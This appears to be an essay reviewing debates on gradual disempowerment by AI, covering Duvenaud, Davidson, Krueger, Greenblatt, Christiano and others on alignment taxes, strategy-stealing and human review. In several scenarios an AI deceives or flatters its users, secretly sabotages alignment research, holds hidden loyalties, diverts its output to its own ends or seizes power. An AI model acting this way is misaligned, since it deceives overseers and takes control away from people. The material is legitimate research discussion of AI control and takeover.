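Duvenaud's main example of winners who lose is the English aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs building factories, yet most of the new wealth went to others. As Duvenaud understands it, the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. He imagines a small group of human owners in a similar position, nominally in charge of a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's. They would produce nothing and make no decisions, and others might stop respecting their property rights.

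The example shows that a group can hold every apparent advantage and still lose its position. But the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were people too. For humans as a whole to lose in this way, AI systems would have to gain wealth and use it for their own purposes. Wiblin suggests that some AI systems might campaign for legal personhood, win the right to own property and then earn higher returns than human investors. Duvenaud agrees that the most productive members of a society are unlikely to remain without rights forever.

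He also gives an example of people already missing out. In 2025, ordinary investors who expected AI to succeed could not buy shares in Anthropic directly because it was a private company. Its stock-market listing would remove this obstacle.

Duvenaud expects a long, comfortable period before the worst losses, in which goods and services become cheap and people live in luxury while the machine economy grows around them. The danger comes when land, energy or another basic resource becomes scarce again. A family living on an acre of land might then seem wasteful, because the same resources could support millions of simulated beings that others considered more deserving. The family could lose its land through ordinary property taxes, which already push some older people out of houses larger than they need.

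Wiblin objects that humans could reserve part of the Earth for themselves by agreement, since machines would have the rest of the solar system. Duvenaud replies that such an agreement needs someone who can enforce it. He compares humans to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. A single government might decide to protect the forest, but if the city grows one house at a time, some neighbour will always want the next piece of land. Duvenaud hopes that AI will make global agreements easier to enforce, but he fears that by then people will have too little influence to shape them.

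Politicians might lose power sooner. Duvenaud expects them to rely on AI advisers until they do little more than pass on the advice. At first this may make them represent voters better. But when perhaps 30% or 40% of people have no work, many will spend their time campaigning for a larger basic income. He argues that a state would collapse if it let them protest as freely and effectively as people can now, so any party in power would have to restrict their freedom. Its leaders would be transitional winners who had more power over their citizens but little choice about how to use it.

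In the interview highlights that Wiblin published, Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%. By doom he means a world in which almost everything he values is gone, whether or not all humans have died. Wiblin had asked him to divide the risk between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but he gave a single figure. He thinks the most likely course is some gradual disempowerment followed by a failure to align AI or a much faster takeover. His estimate is therefore not the probability that the early winners will lose power gradually.

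Duvenaud's estimate also depends heavily on his values. If he considered whatever flourished through competition to be good, he would lower it to 5% or 10%, and the remaining risk would be a lasting dominant power with the wrong values. Most of his pessimism thus comes from his judgement that competition will replace humans and that their replacements will care about growth and little else. He calls himself an amateur in the relevant social sciences and admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would not keep a small share of the income forever. In an enormous economy, a small share could make everyone rich, which would be relative but not absolute disempowerment.

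### Kasirzadeh's accumulating risks

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a more violent way for the early winners to lose. An existential risk threatens humanity with extinction or permanent decline. Kasirzadeh calls the usual scenario of a sudden catastrophe "decisive". Her accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller harms from different AI systems weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

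She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Companies have resisted the taxes that would have paid for an adequate basic income, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

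The winners in this story are richest just before the collapse. Kasirzadeh does not say what happens to them afterwards, but their shares and data centres would be worth little without electricity, customers and courts. They would lose because the economy had stopped working, whereas in the forecast of Kulveit and colleagues the economy can boom while its owners lose control of it. A government that watched only for growing instability could miss that loss of control.

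Kasirzadeh's figures are part of the thought experiment, not predictions. Her claim that society could not recover is the hardest to defend. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but economies recovered, so it does not show that the damage would be permanent.

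### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these gradual forecasts treat people as onlookers. He accuses both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He argues that feedback in their scenarios always makes the danger worse.

Jedlička stresses that people act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not the belief is true. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of AI could likewise cause political upheaval before AI could do what people feared. Jedlička calls such a reaction a "social singularity" if it is strong enough to redirect AI development. If many people believed a forecast of human disempowerment, their reaction might therefore prevent the disempowerment.

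Jedlička expects conflict between people whose income depends on AI and people who have lost their jobs or independence to it. The first group, whom he calls "AI-loyalists", could include employees and suppliers of AI companies as well as their owners. He mentions two precedents for resistance: the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the rioters who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Recent examples include hunger strikes against AI development and strikes over AI in the creative industries. He thinks the workers now under threat may be better placed to organise than earlier ones, because many of them are highly skilled.

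He also doubts that every country would follow the same course. The European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over the economy, so either might limit the damage in ways the United States would not. Early political decisions can also have lasting effects, as when Parliament settled a dispute between British railway companies in 1846 by choosing a standard track width.

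If Jedlička is right, the early winners could lose power to other people long before they lose it to AI. But he acknowledges that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He gives no probabilities and does not say when resistance would succeed.

Some of his criticism goes too far. Kulveit and colleagues discuss taxes on AI, compulsory human oversight and cultural norms against overly autonomous systems, all of which would slow the process. They doubt that these measures would last, because the more profit a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries on the way to collapse. She also describes citizens resisting surveillance and their governments responding by watching them more closely.

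Duvenaud had also predicted mass protests a year before Jedlička's paper, but he expected them to provoke a crackdown. On differences between countries, Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some states give up the economic benefits of AI to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. Their argument holds only if keeping people in charge is expensive and the states that do it cannot protect themselves from the others.

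Jedlička's own precedents also suggest that timing matters. The Luddites did not stop mechanisation, and he concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. A screenwriters' strike puts pressure on film studios because the studios still need the writers' scripts. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual forecasts for a long time before a revolt interrupted them. By then, if Kulveit and colleagues are right, an automated security force might be able to predict unrest and stop it before it became dangerous.

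## The view that a small group of people stays in control

Several critics of Kulveit and colleagues accept that most people may lose power as AI replaces them, but see no good reason why the owners and officials at the top should lose theirs. An automated security force that could stop a revolt would presumably take orders from somebody, and these critics think that somebody would remain human. On this view, many of the early winners would also be the final ones.

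### Davidson's dilemma

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the case for this view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He argues that in any convincing version of gradual disempowerment, either the AI is misaligned, and misalignment is the real problem, or the AI does what its owners want, and power ends up with the few people who control it.

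Davidson reaches this conclusion by considering the economy, culture and the state. In the economy, he expects human owners to keep collecting income from capital after wages have disappeared. In culture, AI systems may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money would still choose what to consume. People ruined by an addictive product would visibly lose status and income, and others would copy those who were doing well. Even an ideology that favoured human extinction would have to appeal to human customers, who have strong instincts against dying. In the state, Davidson agrees that governments might neglect citizens whose work they no longer needed, but he doubts that the dozens of people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would let themselves be pushed aside too, since truthful AI advisers could warn them.

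Kulveit objected in the comments that this treats people's tastes as fixed. Culture largely determines what consumers want, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes the demand for it. He believes that anonymous social media accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money, influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that produced the culture, and that a meme bad enough to cripple someone like Musk would not spread for long because its followers would lose their influence. Kulveit's example shows that great wealth gives little protection against other people's ideas, but not that an owner can lose power this way, since Musk still controls his companies.

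Davidson grants that all humans could lose power even if researchers had solved alignment. He guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He gives no probabilities for those two outcomes, but someone who put each of them at 20% would put universal disempowerment with aligned AI at 2%.

Even if Davidson is right about this dilemma, the early winners are safe only if somebody solves alignment. If AI turns out to be badly misaligned, they could lose everything along with everyone else.

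### How much misalignment the forecast needs

David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that relying on misalignment is "an extremely weak condition". He considers today's AI systems already misaligned and sees the race between AI developers as gradual disempowerment in progress. He also thought Davidson set the bar too high by asking whether the risk was as plausible as an AI takeover or a coup. In his view, it only has to be plausible enough to deserve attention. Davidson accepted part of this and qualified his summary.

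Whether the condition is weak depends on what counts as aligned. Kulveit suggested a modest standard, under which an aligned AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a "not egregiously bad" way. He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with AI that met this standard, and that power need not end up with a few humans. Davidson accepts the definition but still disagrees. If AI resolved such conflicts as well as a fairly competent person would, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

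Krueger's point about today's systems is weaker than it looks, because the forecast covers decades. For the forecast to come true, misalignment has to last until people have handed most of their decisions to AI, and it has to stay mild. A badly misaligned, power-seeking AI would seize power, and the disempowerment would no longer be gradual.

Davidson doubts that AI could stay half-aligned for so long. While people were slowly losing influence, AI companies could have millions of superintelligent systems work on alignment for years, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a human. He expects that if the systems are aligned well enough to make some progress, they will help build better-aligned successors, which will make more progress still. If they are too misaligned for that, he expects the research to stall.

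The research might stall because the AI systems were secretly sabotaging it, which would be the familiar danger of AI that seeks power. It might also stall because the systems did not care about the result and worked only for a good rating. Such systems would have no wish to prevent harder tests and would not hide what they were doing, so Davidson thinks people would probably notice the problem and try to correct it. They might succeed, or they might accidentally create an AI that did seek power, and either outcome would end the half-aligned stage.

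This argument assumes that people can recognise good alignment research when an unreliable AI produces it, although judging work that humans barely understand is a large part of the original problem. Davidson himself mentions other ways the middle state could persist. Alignment might become harder as AI grows more capable and its work more complicated, or companies might learn how to make AI truthful and choose not to. Krueger's main worry is similar. He expects safe AI to perform so much worse than unsafe AI that competition would keep companies from using it, even if they knew how to build it.

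### Can people wait and respond?

Davidson also thinks most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. By the time a coup or an AI takeover became obvious, it might be too late to stop, and a powerful opponent would resist every countermeasure. A slow loss of influence, by contrast, would give people time to study it as it happened, with better AI than they have now. If everyone were losing even the means to live, they would all have an overwhelming reason to act.

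The last point is strongest for absolute disempowerment, because people notice when they go hungry. Relative disempowerment is easier to miss or excuse while living standards are rising. Waiting also looks riskier if Davidson is right about who will hold power. If a slow process leaves a few people in control, the public will have less power to solve the problem as it comes to understand it better, and the people who still have power will be those who gained from the process.

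### Rentier states and the intelligence curse

Some states already show what happens when a government does not need its people's work. A rentier state relies largely on payments from abroad, usually for oil, rather than on taxing its citizens' work. The economist Hossein Mahdavy developed the idea in *The Patterns and Problems of Economic Development in Rentier States* (1970), a study of Iran.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares advanced AI to oil wealth. A government that taxes wages has a selfish reason to build schools and hospitals, since educated and healthy people earn more and pay more tax. A ruler with oil wells gains little income from a school, and can pay for an army and buy support with subsidies. With advanced AI, data centres would provide the income that the wells do, and machines could also replace the soldiers and officials whom an oil state still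 needs. The introduction warns that if full automation made ordinary people unnecessary to the economy, companies would have as little reason as governments to invest in them.

Political scientists disagree about how far oil has this effect. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even outside the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations. Oil governments tax little and spend a lot, which weakens people's demand for a say in government. They can afford larger security forces. And fewer of their people move into the industrial and service jobs in which workers tend to organise.

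Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries that depend on oil may differ from others in ways that also affect democracy, and a dictatorship that fails to develop other industries will depend more heavily on oil. So they followed individual countries over time, with data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and in some tests they became more democratic.

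Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's effect changed partway through the long period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry and began to collect the money themselves, and after that, oil did make a move to democracy less likely. If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of AI depends on who collects the income, and a state that only hosts a foreign company's data centres may gain little independence from its citizens.

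Thad Dunning argues in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can even help democracy in very unequal countries, because oil money lets a government pay for public services without taxing the rich, who then have less reason to support a coup. This would carry over to AI only if the state owned the data centres, because if the rich owned them, the government would still have to tax the rich to pay for public services.

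In a 2015 review of the research, *What Have We Learned About the Resource Curse?*, Ross concluded that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. This is some evidence that rulers who do not need their citizens can keep power, but weaker evidence that an established democracy would fail. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and it still is one. But Norway still taxes wages and needs its people to work, so it has never faced the situation that Drago and Laine describe. No oil state has, because even the richest need soldiers, engineers and often many foreign labourers.

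### Concentration without a coup

In a coup, identifiable people break the rules to seize a government. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes several ways AI could make this easier. An official might have military AI trained to obey him rather than the law. A company might build secret loyalties into systems that it sells to the army, or a foreign power might hack those systems. In each case, the plotters would no longer have to persuade thousands of soldiers to join them or stand aside.

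A small group can gain power gradually, without seizing it at any one moment. Owners can legally replace their staff with AI, buy competitors and lobby politicians. Davidson finds this version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* much more convincing than the version in which all humans lose power. Elites could let competition and cultural change continue, and everyone else would lose power even though nobody had set out to take it.

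80,000 Hours expects power grabs, economic forces and damage to people's understanding of events to reinforce one another. Its main example is a fictional company, Apex AI. In 2029, Apex builds an AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Because China is close behind, the American government brings all AI development under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies provide most of the federal government's tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and its rival Paradox 60% of the computing power behind American AI systems. The council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory if he does, and the proposal fails. These models run on Apex's technology and favour Apex in ways too subtle for less advanced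 AI to detect. By 2035, the executives could seize the council, but they do not need to, because their systems already control what the other members know.

Many early winners in this story are transitional. The president and the government's members of the council gained enormous power when the state took charge of AI, then lost it within a few years, though to a handful of executives rather than to AI. The executives will keep their power only if Apex's AI is really loyal to them. Like the president, they depend on it for information, and they too might be unable to tell if it had goals of its own.

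Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article and works at Forethought, gave a less dramatic example in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. Qureshi had asked why Americans would give up political rights that earlier generations fought for. Hadshar does not expect them to lose the vote. In her example, small groups within the parties still choose the candidates, but they rely on AI from large technology companies, and this AI favours candidates who approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, so voters choose whoever promises the most generous state payments. Voters are getting richer and do not object. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what people believe about questions such as whether AI deserves rights.

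Most voters in the society Hadshar describes are relatively disempowered, though they might well be content, while the oligarchs are not disempowered at all. Someone looking only at household incomes and election turnout could not tell this society from one where AI systems had taken over the oligarchs' decisions too.

Hadshar still worries more about people who pursue power deliberately, and she thinks they will probably be involved. Both scenarios are illustrations by the same author. They show that a few people could conceivably gain control, but they don't establish how likely that is. 80,000 Hours also gives reasons why power might stay dispersed. AI may improve too slowly for one developer to gain a large lead, and competition may give ordinary customers access to very capable models. Would-be dictators could be reluctant to trust AI with a coup because they fear it is misaligned. Most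 people who hold power would lose out if a few rivals took control, so they have a reason to resist.

### Why elite rule could last

Qureshi objected to Hadshar that dictatorships have usually ended eventually. Hadshar replied that Nazi Germany fell because other states conquered it, and that the Soviet Union fell partly because it was visibly losing a competition with countries that were run differently. A group that dominated the whole world would face no such rival.

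A small group of people might stay in control even if several powers remained. Hadshar suggests that these powers could use AI to enforce a permanent agreement dividing resources among their ruling groups. She is unsure whether such binding agreements will ever be technically possible.

A regime whose workers and soldiers were machines would also have little to fear from strikes or mutinies. According to 80,000 Hours, it might even outlast its dictator, since AI systems could keep pursuing his aims after he died.

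That last possibility is hard to classify as either human rule or disempowerment. If AI systems carried out a dead owner's instructions for centuries and no living person could change them, a small group of people would no longer be in control. In Bales's terms, living humanity would be disenfranchised, even though every AI was doing what its owner had wanted.

A secure elite would not have to be cruel. 80,000 Hours points out that rulers with nothing to fear would have one less reason to censor and torture people, and that they could make everyone materially rich while giving up little themselves. But their subjects would have no way to make them treat them well.

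### A story in which nobody wins

Writing on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger said he thinks Kulveit and colleagues are probably right that societies serve people partly because they depend on people's work. But he expects power to go to a few humans, or to AI that is misaligned in a more straightforward way. He turned the critics' doubt into a challenge by asking for one simple story, even a caricature, in which every step is plausible and no human ends up powerful. The story should end with AI systems colonising the stars for purposes no human shares, while the last people slowly starve.

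Roger wanted the story to start from a world in which societies enforce a ban on blatant lying by AI, no powerful society gives AI strong property rights until it is confident that AI shares human values, and there is no global war. He could not see how shareholders in such a world would lose their purchasing power, or why a politician who promised to feed people instead of building gold statues to AI gods would lose an election.

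One of the paper's co-authors answered that serious disempowerment could happen without any of the three safeguards failing completely. He said that much of the harm businesses do comes from pursuing a goal ruthlessly, not from outright lies. He expected the limits on AI rights to weaken first, as competition pushed people to give AI more decision-making power. He identified some pressures but did not give the story Roger had asked for.

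A defender of the forecast, commenting on Davidson's post, suggested that no such story should be necessary, because a beginner can predict that a chess master will beat him without predicting how. The comparison is of limited help, because a chess master is trying to win, whereas Kulveit and colleagues set out to describe a loss that needs no opponent. They therefore cannot rely on an opponent's skill to fill in the missing steps.

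Davidson came closest to meeting the challenge when he tried to make the best case for the view he was criticising. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of states and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular customers. The AI is misaligned but does not seek power. Using it brings a large advantage, and people adopt beliefs that justify using it, such as that it is fine for an AI to spend some resources on its own pointless projects, or that AI ought to replace humanity. AI products flatter their users and play down the long-term risks. Truthful products are still on sale, but most people dismiss their warnings as personal attacks. Eventually, an AI diverts more than 99% of what it produces to its own purposes and passes the rest to its owner.

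Nobody has to starve in this story, so it satisfies only half of Roger's request. Davidson calls it coherent but doubts that beliefs would change so much, because radical cultural change often happens when older generations die, and he does not expect that here. Another commenter replied that old people usually lose their influence long before they die, once they stop working and lose touch.

Davidson then tried the same exercise, assuming alignment is solved. In this scenario, companies know how to make AI truthful but sell flattering AI because customers prefer it. To avoid admitting this, they also deceive themselves, until even their owners have no adviser that will warn them. He found this more convincing than he expected, but still unlikely, because employees would want honest AI for their own use and the companies could run it internally.

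Both of Davidson's stories depend on competition. In the first, some owners see what is happening and would prefer to stay in control, but they have to use the misaligned AI to keep their share of the economy.

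## Does competition punish those who keep control of their AI?

In the first of Davidson's stories, competition forces owners to hand over power. Whether it would do so depends on how much speed or output an owner gives up to keep people in charge of an AI system. This loss is part of what AI researchers call the alignment tax. Krueger argued about it with Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*.

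### Krueger's two teams

Krueger imagines two rival teams, A and B, each made up of people and AI systems, with people in charge at first. The people in A ask their AI to make A as powerful as possible within a week. The people in B ask their AI to do the same for B, provided that they are sure to stay in charge. Only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. Krueger predicts that A will survive but that its people will no longer be in charge.

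Part of this prediction follows from logic alone. B's AI has fewer strategies to choose from, because it must discard any that might put B's people out of power. The best strategy on a shorter list cannot beat the best one on the full list, so B can win only by luck. But B can do equally well if one of the most powerful strategies also leaves people in charge. Krueger therefore has to show that keeping people in control puts B at a real disadvantage.

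One of his reasons is speed. Once AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, he thinks it will be "organizational suicide" to wait hours or weeks for people to reach an informed decision. He also expects it to remain expensive to verify that an AI is aligned, even when it is. An owner who launches a system without the checks gets ahead of one who pays for them.

Krueger imagines an AI telling its owners that it can build a successor that will make them win but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. He expects people to accept. One such gamble would probably turn out well, but after seven, if the risks were independent, the chance that every successor was aligned would be less than half.

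Zvi Mowshowitz sides with Krueger in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects people to lose control even if everyone has a highly capable AI that obeys its user. He thinks the best way to achieve a goal will be to give it to an AI and let the AI gather resources without interference, so people who keep interfering will lose to those who don't.

Greenblatt questions the assumption that only one team can survive. He would rather know how much power B loses relative to A, and whether it keeps losing more. He also suggests that B's people should ask for as much power as they can expect to hold, instead of insisting on certainty. They could then accept a small risk when removing it would make them lose the race.

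### Strategy-stealing

Greenblatt's main reply relies on strategy-stealing, an idea from game theory. If the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move, which never does harm in this game, and then use the same strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have such a strategy.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano applies this idea to competition with AI. He assumes that people with aligned AI can copy any strategy open to an unaligned rival with similar resources, and so keep their share of influence over the future. If the rival builds factories as fast as it can, their AI can do the same, and people can decide later what the factories should make. The argument is a proof in noughts and crosses, where both players have the same moves, but only an assumption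 in the economy, and it fails where the rival can do something that people cannot copy.

On this assumption, B's AI can pursue power in the same way as A's. It only has to spend a little on keeping B's people alive and let them decide what happens to the resources in the long run. Greenblatt estimates that feeding everyone on Earth costs about 1% of the world's output today, and the share would fall as AI made the economy grow. He concludes that B would lose almost nothing.

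Another commenter thought this ignored competition between firms. In his example, one company spends $10,000 a month, half on a human employee and half on five AI workers. Its rival spends the same amount on ten AI workers. Investors will prefer the rival, and the company with the employee will go bankrupt. Greenblatt accepted that people might all lose their jobs quickly but said this was different from losing control. The rival's shareholders are still people, and they can receive its profits without working for it. The commenter then agreed that some humans could keep control while most lost it.

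Duvenaud credits Greenblatt with the related point that AI aligned to a person or organisation would eventually work against disempowerment on their behalf. This is partly why he thinks gradual disempowerment may be an extension of the alignment problem.

Strategy-stealing has several known exceptions. Most obviously, alignment may fail, and people cannot copy a strategy with an AI that does not work for them. People may also make mistakes. The cryptographer Wei Dai objected to Christiano that an AI which respects its user's short-term wishes will also respect the user's errors, and that people may not understand a complex strategy well enough to approve it. Christiano replied that the user need not choose the strategy. The user could simply tell the AI to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of the company and its profits. That answers the objection only if the AI is better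 than its user at judging what staying in control means.

People also want things other than influence. Christiano gives an example in which unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources and humans hold 99%. The AI spends all its resources on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs on it. The AI could end up with about 10% of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, because people who care about the long term can still copy the AI's strategy, and a majority could tax those who save. But anyone who keeps spending more on present comforts than the AI does will fall further behind every year.

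Another difficulty is that an engineered disease can kill people without damaging data centres, so an unaligned AI could threaten to use one at less risk to itself. Greenblatt hopes people could be well protected against such diseases within a year or two of having vastly superhuman AI. He finds it quite plausible that over half of humanity could die in conflicts during the transition, but he thinks some people would survive and stay in control.

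### Paying once or paying repeatedly

Greenblatt thinks he and Krueger disagree mainly because Krueger expects a perpetual alignment tax, whereas Greenblatt expects a one-time tax to achieve a good deal. An example with invented numbers shows how much this difference matters.

Suppose A and B start with equal power, and A's power grows by 10% in each period. If keeping control costs B one percentage point of growth every time, B grows by 9%, and after *t* periods its power relative to A's is

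(1.09/1.10)^*t*

Alternatively, B might lose 30% of its power at the start and then grow as fast as A.

| Periods | B's power relative to A's, with a recurring cost of one point | B's power relative to A's, after a single loss of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.70 |

The recurring loss looks trivial, and for the first 39 periods it harms B less than the single loss does. After that it harms B more, and B's share keeps shrinking towards zero. B's people would be disempowered in relative terms, even though B's power never falls. After 200 periods, B has about 30 million times the power it started with, but less than a sixth of A's.

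The burden of keeping control of AI could also shrink over time. *Safety tax functions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts problems that engineers can solve once with problems that keep changing. Error-correcting codes, which engineers can reuse, allow computers to send messages over a noisy line with little overhead. Computer security needs ongoing work because each new system gives attackers new ways in. Many problems are a mixture, requiring a large effort at first and a smaller, permanent effort afterward.

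If B at first grows one percentage point per period slower than A, and that gap halves every ten periods, B never falls below about 87% of A's power. So a disadvantage that never fully disappears need not ruin B if it shrinks fast enough. But according to the same essay, the burden of safety will probably be heaviest while AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. That would make B weakest in the years when a rival might be able to gain a permanent lead.

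*Linkpost Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* distinguishes three burdens of aligning a model. The development tax is the researchers' time, computing power and human feedback that alignment requires. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay if a company releases a model later in order to align it. The performance tax is any capability the model loses through alignment, which affects customers whenever they use it. The first two recur with each new model unless the company's methods carry over.

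Delay does limited damage if B can train its next model while it tests the current one. Suppose B tests each model for a month before using it. B then stays one month behind A, and with growth of 10% a month it keeps about 91% of A's power indefinitely. If B must instead finish testing before it starts the next model, it falls another month behind with every generation.

Evidence on the performance tax mildly supports Greenblatt. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model for following instructions, the model got worse at some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most, but not all, of the loss by mixing ordinary training text into the process. In other cases, alignment training has improved a model's scores. But these tests measured how performance changes when a model is trained to be more helpful and better behaved, not when people make sure they can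 still control an AI running a company.

That burden could be almost any size. Vivek Hebbar, in notes for a debate on the alignment tax, uses the term for a world where several developers keep competing and aligned AI needs between 1% and 100 times more computing power. B could easily absorb an extra 1%, but at 100 times more it could run only about one aligned system for every hundred of A's.

Krueger and Greenblatt also mean different things by control. If people must approve each decision, the relative delay grows as AI gets faster. Take a project that needs 100 hours of work, five of them for human review, and suppose AI can do all of it a thousand times faster. A automates everything, including the review, and finishes in six minutes. B keeps the human review and needs just over five hours, about 50 times as long. A human who only decides how to spend the profits, and who can replace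 the AI, slows nothing down from day to day. Greenblatt is happy to let AI make the decisions and asks "who ultimately gets to spend the profits". Krueger is probably right that close supervision will become a large and continuing competitive disadvantage. Greenblatt is probably right that owners can keep the final say with little disadvantage, provided that the AI is aligned and they know it.

### Greenblatt's race between two companies

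Greenblatt also worked out what might happen if alignment is not solved in advance. In his scenario, A and B are companies starting a period of very rapid AI progress, and governments do nothing. A is content for its AI systems and their successors to hold power, while B wants its own people to control as many resources as possible. Either company may be ahead by up to three months, with every gap equally likely, and the winner takes everything.

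If alignment is already solved, B loses almost nothing by staying in control and wins nearly half the time. Otherwise, B spends an extra month on safety. It now wins the race only if it started with a lead of more than a month, which happens in two of the six months in the range. Greenblatt guesses that the month's work has a 50% chance of success. B's people therefore end up in control with a probability of

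2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

B's chance has fallen from a half to a sixth. The delay explains only part of this fall, because it lowers B's chance of winning the race from a half to a third. The rest comes from the possibility that B wins with an AI it has failed to align.

Greenblatt treats the loss as a large but one-time setback. He adds that it isn't gradual disempowerment, since B's people lose power because alignment failed or because A's people did not care about keeping control. If A's people did care, the companies might agree to go more slowly, although he admits this might not work.

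The result depends heavily on how close the race is. If the possible leads ran from minus twelve months to plus twelve, a month's delay would lower B's chance of finishing first from 50% to only 46%. If they ran from minus one month to plus one, the same delay would leave B with no chance.

A delay reduces a company's chance of winning by a much larger proportion when it has more rivals. Suppose each company is equally likely to finish at any time within the same six months, independently of the others, and B then takes an extra month. Against one rival, B's chance of finishing first falls from 50% to 35%. Against nine, it falls from 10% to 1.6%, because at least one of them will probably finish early. If a single winner takes everything, Krueger's prediction is therefore more likely to hold in a crowded race.

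### What human review costs firms today

Many companies already have people check what AI produces, so some of the time this takes can be measured. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and allowed them to use AI on a randomly chosen half or so. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and tidying its work. The tools date from early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. At the time, though, a team that skipped the review would not have beaten its competitors, because so many of the suggestions were bad that it would have published broken code.

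Review can also become a bottleneck as AI produces more. *The AI Productivity Paradox* (Faros AI, 2025) analysed data from more than 10,000 software developers. Teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more code changes, but the time needed to review each change rose by 91%. Faros sells software for measuring such work, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from others in many ways. Still, the pattern fits Krueger's argument about speed.

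*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled the results of 106 experiments, provides better evidence on when human involvement makes results worse. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Working together improved the result when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made it worse when the AI was better.

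As AI improves, more work should fall into the second group, and firms will have a stronger reason to remove the reviewer. But most of these experiments scored people's performance on short tasks and did not include the rare disasters that a reviewer might prevent, such as an AI quietly transferring a company's money. A firm that judged its reviewers only by everyday results would also leave out those disasters, and so undervalue the reviewers.

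Some firms already check very little of what their AI produces. In a survey for McKinsey's *The State of AI* (2025), 27% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said employees checked everything it produced before using it. About as many said employees checked a fifth of it or less. The survey does not show whether firms had given up checking under competitive pressure or had never started. Some unchecked output, such as notes for an internal meeting, may also do no harm.

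A firm can also keep human reviewers without having them do any real review. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that the American health insurer used an algorithm to pick out claims for rejection. A doctor still had to sign each refusal, but over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. The algorithm was much simpler than today's AI, but the case shows how an organisation can avoid nearly all the cost of human control while appearing to keep it.

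None of this evidence settles whether strict review is a recurring cost that slows a firm's growth. A researcher would have to compare the growth of similar firms with and without strict review over several years. Even a lasting difference in costs would matter less if customers or insurers preferred the careful firms.

### Where a small disadvantage would be fatal

The harshest effect in Krueger's model arises because only one team survives each week. In ordinary markets, by contrast, firms with loyal customers, patents or a good location can survive for decades with higher costs than their rivals.

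Competition can still work slowly if nobody goes bankrupt. Suppose firms that keep control of their AI own 99% of an economy and grow by 9% in each period, while firms that do not own the other 1% and grow by 10%. The faster-growing firms would need about 500 periods to own half the economy. If a period is a year, that leaves plenty of time to change the rules, but if AI makes the economy grow this fast every month, it takes only about 42 years. If keeping control reduced growth by five points instead of one, they would need about 99 periods. A one-point gap is hardly an emergency at today's pace, but a larger gap or much faster growth could create one within a working lifetime.

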